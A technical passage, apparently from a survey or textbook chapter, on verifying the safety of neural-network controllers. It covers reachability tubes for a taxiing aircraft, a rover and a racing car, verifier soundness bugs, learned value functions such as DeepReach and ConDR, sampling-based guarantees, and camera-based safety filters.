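Their first case is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates its distance from the centreline, p, and its heading, θ, from a wing-mounted camera. A fixed formula turns the estimates into a turning rate:

u = tan(a·p̂ + b·θ̂), with a = −0.013 and b = −0.44.

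The aircraft fails if it is 10 m or more from the centreline. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on runway images from a flight simulator and chose error bounds that contain a given share of those errors, called the coverage. The tangent is increasing over the relevant range, so the worst errors always lie at their bounds and the minimum in the Hamiltonian has an exact formula.

The grid had 101 points in each of three dimensions, about a million in total. For a horizon of 20 s, each computation took at most 2 s on a graphics processor. An aircraft that starts on the centreline is provably safe up to a coverage of 0.9968, but not at 0.997.

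The coverage applies to single images, not to whole runs. At ten images a second, a 20 s run would contain 200 images, of which an average of 0.64 would have an error outside the bounds. The images also came from a simulator, so a real camera may produce larger errors.

Lin and colleagues then varied a and b and found values that are still safe at 0.997. The unsafe values caused two kinds of failure. With a strong response to distance, the aircraft overcorrects when its position estimate is wrong. With a strong response to heading, it drifts off course while the estimated heading is in line with the runway.

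The second case is a rover that drives among obstacles at 1 m/s in the dark. For every second since it last used its headlights, the bound on its position error grows by 0.1 m in each direction and the bound on its heading error grows by 0.02 radians. Lin and colleagues checked two controllers, a planner whose actions they had stored on a grid and a neural network trained to imitate the planner. They used 100 points for each of the three state variables and for time, or 100 million in total. Bounding the controllers' actions took about 30 minutes, and solving the equation took about 20 s.

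They compared the planner's tube with random testing. They simulated 10,000 runs from every state on the grid, with randomly drawn estimation errors, and recorded the worst result. The estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, which would normally suggest that more runs would add little. Yet the random runs missed many of the unsafe states in the tube. Loose bounds can't explain the difference, because the program calculated the planner's worst action exactly and produced error sequences that end in a collision.

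Gupta and Hwang could reasonably use sampling as a standard of comparison because their true dynamics are deterministic, so each run depended only on its initial state. The rover's runs also depend on the whole sequence of estimation errors.

The network's tubes were consistently larger than the planner's. Lin and colleagues attribute this to imperfect imitation and to loose bounds from α,β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN. They also used the tubes to calculate how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state. In simulation, a rover that used these times to decide when to switch on its headlights avoided the collisions that had occurred without headlights.

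### Grid tubes and set-based tubes

Lin and colleagues also compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a set-propagation tool. Both tools computed backward tubes for a rover and one round obstacle of radius 1 m. The rover used a ReLU policy with two layers of 128 neurons, and its estimation error had fixed bounds. The grid had 100 points in each of three dimensions. NNV ran the dynamics backward in time and divided the obstacle into 100 slices by heading.

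| Horizon | Volume, RoVer-CoRe | Volume, NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

RoVer-CoRe took about 27 s on a graphics processor, compared with about 15 minutes for NNV on 24 processor cores. A tighter setting of NNV reduced the ratio at 1 s to 2.04 but was impractical for longer horizons.

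Lin and colleagues attribute the rising ratio to the wrapping effect, which accumulates from step to step. But every tube contains the obstacle itself, which has a volume of π · 2π ≈ 19.7. With that volume subtracted from each tube, the ratio is between 3.6 and 4.1 at every horizon and doesn't rise. The set-based tube is therefore already far too wide after half a second, relative to the states it adds to the obstacle.

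A grid tube can be slightly too small, so an engineer could use the set-based tube to certify starting states and the grid tube to estimate how many of the rejected states are probably safe.

### A verified racing car in a real hallway

Agreement in a simulator doesn't show that the model resembles the real system. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested the resemblance with a small racing car that drove through a hallway at up to 2.4 m/s. The car measured its distance from the walls with LiDAR, a laser sensor, and a neural network used 21 of these distances to choose the steering angle.

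They trained twelve such networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. They then used the tool Verisig to try to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s from every starting position in a strip 20 cm wide. Verisig succeeded for seven networks after they cut the strip into pieces of 0.5 or 0.2 cm. It ran out of time on four others and crashed on one, so those five were undecided.

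Each network then drove the real car ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified hallway. The table shows the runs in which the car didn't hit a wall, grouped by algorithm and verdict.

| Networks | Surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, undecided (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
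| TD3, undecided (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The verified networks should never have hit a wall, but they did in 6 of 70 runs with reflective surfaces covered and in 23 of 70 with them uncovered. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to LiDAR faults. When a ray bounces off a reflective surface, the sensor may not detect the wall in that direction. The proofs didn't cover this fault because the model left it out.

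In the covered hallway, 91% of the verified networks' runs and 90% of the undecided networks' runs were safe. Ivanov and colleagues write that the verification result was strongly correlated with safe performance there, but these counts don't support a difference between the two groups. The counts suggest that the model described the covered hallway fairly well. In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm mattered far more than the verdict, and the two verified DDPG networks did worst.

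Simulations with sensor faults predicted the real car's behavior better. Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays at random near the turn and simulated four of the networks, which were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car in the unmodified hallway, the same four were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. This suggests adding known sensor faults to the error set before computing a tube, though the tube may then reach the wall. Ivanov and colleagues could not train a network that withstood the faults.

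### When the verifier is wrong

Even with a correct model and error set, a bug in the verification software can produce a false proof. Such bugs are hard to find on difficult problems, where one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore trained small image-style classifiers with known counterexamples built in. The training made each network fail at chosen inputs but behave correctly at the inputs that ordinary searches try. They kept only the counterexamples that strong searches, including one with 1,000 restarts, failed to find, which left 206 across 26 networks.

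α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou falsely proved some of these networks correct. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both use. Its calculations for layers that average over small windows of their input were valid only if neighbouring windows neither overlapped nor left gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. None of the tested tools gave a false proof for the plain fully connected ReLU networks, the type most common in control policies.

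Agreement between two tools can be weak evidence if they share a library. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists auto_LiRPA as the basis of CROWN-Reach. α,β-CROWN also uses auto_LiRPA, so comparing the two tools wouldn't reveal a bug in that library.

Verification tools still give wrong answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports no incorrect results or missing counterexamples for five of the thirteen tools, one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an early prototype. These counts may overstate the number of false proofs because they include missing counterexamples, or understate it because a false proof may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. To help catch unnoticed false proofs, the competition includes 100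 networks built from logic formulas whose answers are known in advance. Its organisers want tools eventually to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original constraints exactly. If its output satisfies the constraints only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't refute another tool's proof. A simulated run that barely touches the unsafe set needs similar care. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be right about a network in exact arithmetic but wrong about the deployed network, whose output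 depends on rounding and the order of operations.

### Tests to run

The following tests check the software first, then the computation for the policy in question, and finally the error set on the real machine.

1. Run the check on cases with known answers. The cart's policy of commanding speed 3 − x is a small ReLU network, ReLU(3 − x) − ReLU(x − 3). With an error of up to 0.1 and a horizon of 2.8, a cart from [0, 2] gets no further than 3.1 − 1.1e^(−2.8) ≈ 3.033. The policy is therefore safe if the unsafe set begins at 3.05 and unsafe if it begins at 3.02. A set-propagation tool must never return "safe" for the second case, and a reasonably tight one should return it for the first. A grid program that fails the second case needs a finer grid or a wider safety margin.

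2. Repeat this with a larger system. One benchmark described by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues concerns two aircraft on a possible collision course. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the aircraft stay far enough apart for initial climb rates of −19.5 and −22.5 ft/s but not for −25.5 and −28.5. Four tools agree on all four answers. To get an unsafe case for the machine at hand, an engineer can retrain its policy with a deliberate fault, as Rober and colleagues did with their ground robot.

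3. Simulate runs of the learned model with errors from D and check that every state lies in the forward tube. If a state lies clearly outside an over-approximated tube, the software has a bug, even if the verdict happens to be right. The verifier ACT, one of the entrants described by Ladner and colleagues, makes a similar comparison between sampled network runs and its computed bounds.

4. Refine the grid. Halve the spacing and the time step, compute the backward tube again, and measure how far its edge moves. Do this twice. If the second shift isn't clearly smaller than the first, the grid is still too coarse. With three state variables, each halving multiplies the work by 16, so the 2 s taxiing computation would take about half a minute and then about nine minutes.

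5. Confirm every overlap with the unsafe set by simulation, starting with the corners of the initial set. In the airplane and double-pendulum benchmarks, the tool JuliaReach found violations by starting from the highest value in every dimension, after at most 7 and 18 control periods. If the corners are safe, continue with a directed search over the errors. Repeat any failing run with the deployed code on the machine's own processor, and store it with the verdict. The 2025 competition report shows why: its results table marks the attitude-control benchmark as falsified by immrax, while the text describes it as verified.

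6. Enlarge the error set and check that the safe subset doesn't grow. On a grid, V must not rise at any point, provided that both runs use the basic first-order scheme with the same grid, time step and smoothing coefficient. Take the time step and the coefficient from the run with the larger set, since it has the higher speeds. With set propagation, a "safe" verdict can appear as D grows without any bug, because CROWN's bounds sometimes get tighter over a wider range. For ReLU(z) − z, which is never negative, the usual choice of slope gives a lower bound of −0.9 if z lies in [−1, 0.9] but 0 if z lies in [−1, 1]. The proof for the larger set then covers the smaller one too.

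7. Run the real machine under the final policy and compare the recorded errors with D. Counting crashes alone gives little information, since ten clean runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. Each run also yields an error for every time step, and one clearly outside D refutes the error bound even if the run ends safely. For a machine like the racing car, the engineer should compare the raw sensor readings with the sensor model as well, because a missing LiDAR ray appears there before the car hits anything.

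## Systems with too many dimensions for an exhaustive check

The grid computations described so far had at most three state variables. A quadrotor has 12, and a robot that acts from camera images has no short list of state variables. As the number grows, a proof over all states requires too much computation, and a probabilistic claim replaces it. For camera-based robots, engineers don't have even a probabilistic claim and rely on a monitor that they can test but not prove correct.

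### What a grid costs

With 100 points per dimension, each additional state variable multiplies the number of stored values by 100.

| State variables | Values | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 4 MB |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 MB |
| 5 | 10 billion | 40 GB |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 TB |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 400 million TB |

Computing time grows at least as fast. The computation for the taxiing aircraft took up to 2 s for about a million points, so a trillion points would take about 23 days at the same rate. A coarser grid needs fewer points but makes the tube less accurate. With 20 points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid has only 64 million values, but each cell spans about a twentieth of the range, and the edge of the tube may be off by a whole cell.

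No computer can store a full ten-dimensional grid at a useful resolution. Gupta and Hwang acknowledge the exponential growth but argue that it doesn't matter much, because their toolbox, helperOC, has handled problems with ten dimensions and most physical systems fit within that limit. Ten-dimensional results like these rely on splitting the system into smaller parts. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that exact methods reach higher dimensions only if the dynamics decompose into self-contained subsystems. Suppose a drone has four state variables for each horizontal direction and two for its height, and none of the three groups affects the others. Two four-dimensional grids and one two-dimensional grid then need about 200 million values, or 800 MB.

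A neural-network policy usually destroys this structure because it computes every action from all ten variables, so the drone's motion in one direction depends on its position and speed in the others. A learned model can mix the variables in the same way. The ten-dimensional results therefore don't apply to a fixed neural-network policy.

Set propagation has produced forward tubes in up to 72 dimensions, but a forward tube doesn't show which starting states are safe. Computing a backward tube in many dimensions requires another way to store the value function V.

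### A network in place of the grid

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) stores V in a neural network that takes a state and a time as input. The computation required depends on how complicated the tube is, not directly on the number of dimensions. The paper demonstrates the method on a nine-dimensional collision problem with several vehicles and a ten-dimensional problem in which vehicles meet at a narrow passage.

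Training doesn't need any solved examples:

1. Draw random states and times.
2. At each one, compute the network's value and its slopes.
3. Insert them into the Hamilton–Jacobi equation and measure by how much the equation fails to hold. Call this the equation error.
4. Adjust the network to make the equation error smaller, and repeat.

Training begins at the horizon, where V equals l, and gradually extends to earlier times. The choice of random states matters a great deal. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Park and Tu (2026) draw them along simulated trajectories, steered by the controls and disturbances that are optimal according to the current network, with some noise added. Their method often matched the safety results of a leading solver that needs several training stages and extra simulated data, and gave a more accurate V.

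The equation error never reaches zero everywhere, so the states where the network's V ≤ 0 may miss part of the tube. For the cart with an error of up to 0.1, V should fall by 1.1 for each unit of horizon. If the network's V falls by only 1.08, it is 0.056 too high after 2.8 time units, and the edge of the safe subset moves from 1.92 to 1.976. The network then wrongly labels a start at 1.95 as safe.

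Givens and colleagues prove the general rule that if the network's V never exceeds l and falls too slowly by at most δ at every state and time, then V is too high by at most δT. Removing all starting states with V ≤ δT would restore the proof. However, finitely many samples can't establish a δ that holds everywhere.

### Sampling the learned tube

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, proposed using simulation to correct a learned tube. The learned value function V implies a policy of taking the action that raises V fastest. Simulating this policy once from a starting state shows whether that state is safe. Let δ be the largest learned value among all starting states that fail. Every starting state with a value above δ is then safe, so moving the boundary from V = 0 to V = δ corrects the tube.

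Finding δ exactly would take infinitely many runs, one from every state, so scenario optimisation uses a random sample instead. The program shifts the boundary to the highest value among the failures it has found, then samples again, and repeats this until a sample contains no failures. A single badly misjudged state can therefore move the boundary far enough to exclude many good starting states.

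Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, made the method less sensitive to such outliers. They choose a boundary, draw N random starts from the states above it, simulate each one, and count the k failures. They then choose ε and β so that

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the states above the boundary is unsafe.

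If k = 0, the sum is (1 − ε)^N, as for the clean runs in the first section. For ε = 0.0001, lowering β from 0.05 to 10⁻¹⁶ raises the number of runs needed from about 30,000 to only about 368,000. With β that small, an engineer can also test a thousand boundaries and keep the chance of a wrong guarantee to at most 10⁻¹³.

Lin and Bansal derive the same formula from conformal prediction, scoring each run by its closest approach to the unsafe set. They also prove more generally that the usual form of conformal prediction, which calibrates on separate data, reduces to scenario optimisation, so the two repairs give identical guarantees.

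Lin and Bansal's main test had three cars and nine state variables. With 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs, the formula gives a safe share of at least 99.979% at 90% confidence. At β = 10⁻¹⁶, tolerating some failures lowered the guaranteed share from 99.999% to 99.974% but enlarged the certified volume by 45%. In a harder problem, where a rocket had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no boundary reached the target of 99.99%. After they retrained the network on simulated outcomes, weighting overestimates of V a thousand times as heavily as underestimates, they could certify a sizeable region.

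Like the conformal guarantees for trajectories, this one allows a small share of starting states to be unsafe. In many dimensions, a region can be wide in every variable and still fill a tiny share of the volume. A box that spans 35% of the range of each of nine variables fills only 0.008% of the state space, so a guarantee of 99.99% doesn't rule out an unsafe region of that size.

The simulated runs also omit the error set D, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Their guarantee therefore applies only to the learned model, unless the simulation can find the worst error sequence for each starting state.

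### Training the errors towards the safe side

DeepReach penalises a V that falls too slowly as much as one that falls too fast, although only the first error is dangerous. Givens and colleagues tested systems with 3 to 13 state variables and found the dangerous error at 25% to 52% of sampled points. Their method, ConDR, reduced this to between 1% and 3%.

ConDR subtracts a positive amount from l, so V can never exceed l. It also trains V to fall faster than the equation requires, by a margin ε, and adds a penalty to stop the network from labelling every state unsafe. If training were perfect, V would be too low by at most εT.

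The margin ε can also account for modelling error if it is at least as large as the error term in the Hamiltonian, Σ|pᵢ|Δᵢ. For the cart, the slope is −1 and the error bound is 0.1, so training on the exact model with ε = 0.1 would give the correct edge, 1.92. When Givens and colleagues changed the speeds of two simulated aircraft, the collision rate stayed roughly constant until the relative change reached about ε.

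In a six-dimensional collision problem with a known solution, ConDR labelled 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach. However, it also labelled 0.65% of the safe states as unsafe, compared with 0.32% for DeepReach. Starting from states known to be safe, aircraft that used ConDR to decide when and how to evade still collided in 7.8% of runs against an opponent trained to cause collisions, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach. The evasive action depends on the slopes of V, which may be wrong even where its sign, and therefore the label, is right.

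For systems without a known solution, Givens and colleagues measured the equation error at 200,000 random points. This gives a bound that holds on 99% of the domain with 99.9% confidence. They don't call the result a formal certificate, because their proof needs the bound to hold everywhere. A trajectory that starts where the bound holds may pass through the other 1%, and the errors there affect the value at its start.

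### Best control and a fixed policy

DeepReach, ConDR and the tests by Lin and Bansal all assume the best possible control. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), who train one safety filter for several types of robot in *CrossSafe*, describe the unsafe set that results from this assumption as the states that lead to failure "under any policy".

The tube of a fixed policy can be much larger than the best-control tube. If a controller can command any speed between −1 and 1, it can always drive the cart away from the missing track, even with an error of 0.1. The best-control tube is then only the missing track, [5, 6], while the tube of the policy that always commands speed 1 is [1.92, 6]. Checking this policy against the best-control tube would certify every start in [0, 2], including those in [1.92, 2], from which the cart can crash.

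In discrete time, where f returns the next state, the best-control value satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over a of V(f(x, a)) }.

To evaluate a fixed policy, replace the maximum with the policy's own action:

V(x) = min{ l(x), V(f(x, π(x))) }.

With a learned model f̂ that predicts the next state and an error set D, the second term becomes the minimum of V(f̂(x, π(x)) + d) over all d in D. The computation starts with V = l, and each application of the equation adds one step to the horizon. It can't start from an arbitrary function, because a constant below the lowest value of l also satisfies the equation and would label every state unsafe.

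The sampling test of Lin and Bansal is easy to adapt because each run already follows one fixed policy. An engineer can substitute the policy being checked and sample starting states from the initial set. The formula then bounds the share of starting states from which this policy fails.

For small systems, a learned value function can still give a proof that covers all states. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a small network to mark a safe set for a fixed policy. A mixed-integer program then checks that every state in the set is safe and that the policy's next state is also in the set. If both conditions hold, the set is invariant and the safety guarantee has no time limit. If not, training continues with counterexamples. To find counterexamples without running the slow verifier each time, the method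 uses decision trees to map whole regions where the conditions fail.

| System | State variables | Share of safe states certified | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97.4% | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.6% | 1,287 s |
| Small racing car | 4 | 61.6% | 1,729 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 45.0% | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 69.9% | 1,732 s |

The value networks in this table had only 64 hidden neurons. The proof also treats a neural-network model of the closed loop as exact, although Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin for the model's error.

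In a more realistic simulation of the racing car, the verified policy on its own collided in four of five runs. The proof covers only starts in the certified set and a simplified model in which the free space on either side never changes. The simulation added obstacles, disturbances and a steering delay, so the collisions don't contradict the proof. Clement and colleagues also used the certificate as a filter, which let an ordinary controller drive and switched to the verified policy, or braked, when necessary. With this filter, the car had no collisions in five runs.

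### Robots that act from camera images

Some failures are hard to express as a distance between positions. A robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end will spill them, but the camera can't see where the sweets are inside the bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, 2025) therefore compute the unsafe set inside a world model, which is a pair of networks trained on recordings of the robot. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, and a transition network predicts the next latent state for each action.

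A third network, trained on images labelled as safe or failed, takes the place of l. The value function then comes from reinforcement learning inside the world model, with the equation

V(z) = (1 − γ)l(z) + γ·min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where z is the latent state, z′ the predicted next one, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discount gives the equation a unique solution, but it also weakens the effect of distant failures. Suppose l is 1 before a certain failure and −1 from then on. With γ = 0.98, V is negative only during the last 34 steps before the failure. A filter that intervenes at V ≤ 0.3, the threshold that Nakamura and colleagues used on their real arm, would detect this failure 51 steps ahead.

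The first test of the method used a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid gives the correct answer. The world model was trained on 2,000 random drives, recorded as images together with the car's heading, and had a latent state of 544 numbers. The learned value labelled 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe and 2.7% of the safe states as unsafe. The learned safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states that the grid had shown to be safe.

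In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. It knocked at least one over in 36% of 50 runs without the filter and in 20% with it. In one unsafe run of 28 steps, the value function flagged the run as unsafe at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The failure classifier did so only once the blocks had fallen.

For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories with a bag of Skittles, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. They then trained a policy to lift the bag by its closed end, which usually spills the sweets. The filter reduced runs with a spill from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. It also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The encoder may have encoded these bags as similar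 to the Skittles bag, while the transition network had not been trained on how they move.

Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation lacks formal assurances, because the world model, the failure classifier and the value function may all be wrong. Sampling inside the world model can't provide these assurances, since it would only measure how often the world model predicts a failure. A claim about the real robot requires real runs. Lin and Bansal's formula gives an upper bound of 51% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, for 4 failures in 15 runs. An error set is also hard to define. An engineer can compare predicted latent states with those that the encoder computes from the next images, but if a safe and a dangerous arrangement of sweets look the same from outside the bag, the encoder can't distinguish them.

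*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adds a calibrated error margin to this kind of filter. Before each action, its program, ACoFi, predicts the action's safety value. After the next image arrives, ACoFi computes the value again and records how much too high the prediction was. It subtracts a high quantile of these past errors from the next prediction and switches to the learned safety policy if the result is too low. The quantile rises after an error larger than allowed and otherwise falls slightly.

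This adjustment works without exchangeable data. Over T steps, the share of errors larger than allowed differs from a chosen rate α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(Tλ),

where α₁ is the initial setting and λ the size of the adjustments. With α = α₁ = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, the share is at most 21.7%. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits how often a prediction is much higher than the value computed one step later, but both numbers come from the same learned value function. If that function rates a dangerous situation as safe at every step, the program records no error.

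ACoFi was tested on a simulated car that drives to goals among obstacles and uses only camera images. The table shows averages per run of 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe if the learned value is too low, whether or not the car hits anything.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 |

ACoFi had far fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold, but with either filter the car reached at most about a fifth as many goals as it did without one. Unsafe steps are counted using the same function whose errors ACoFi is meant to correct, so a count of actual collisions would be stronger evidence.
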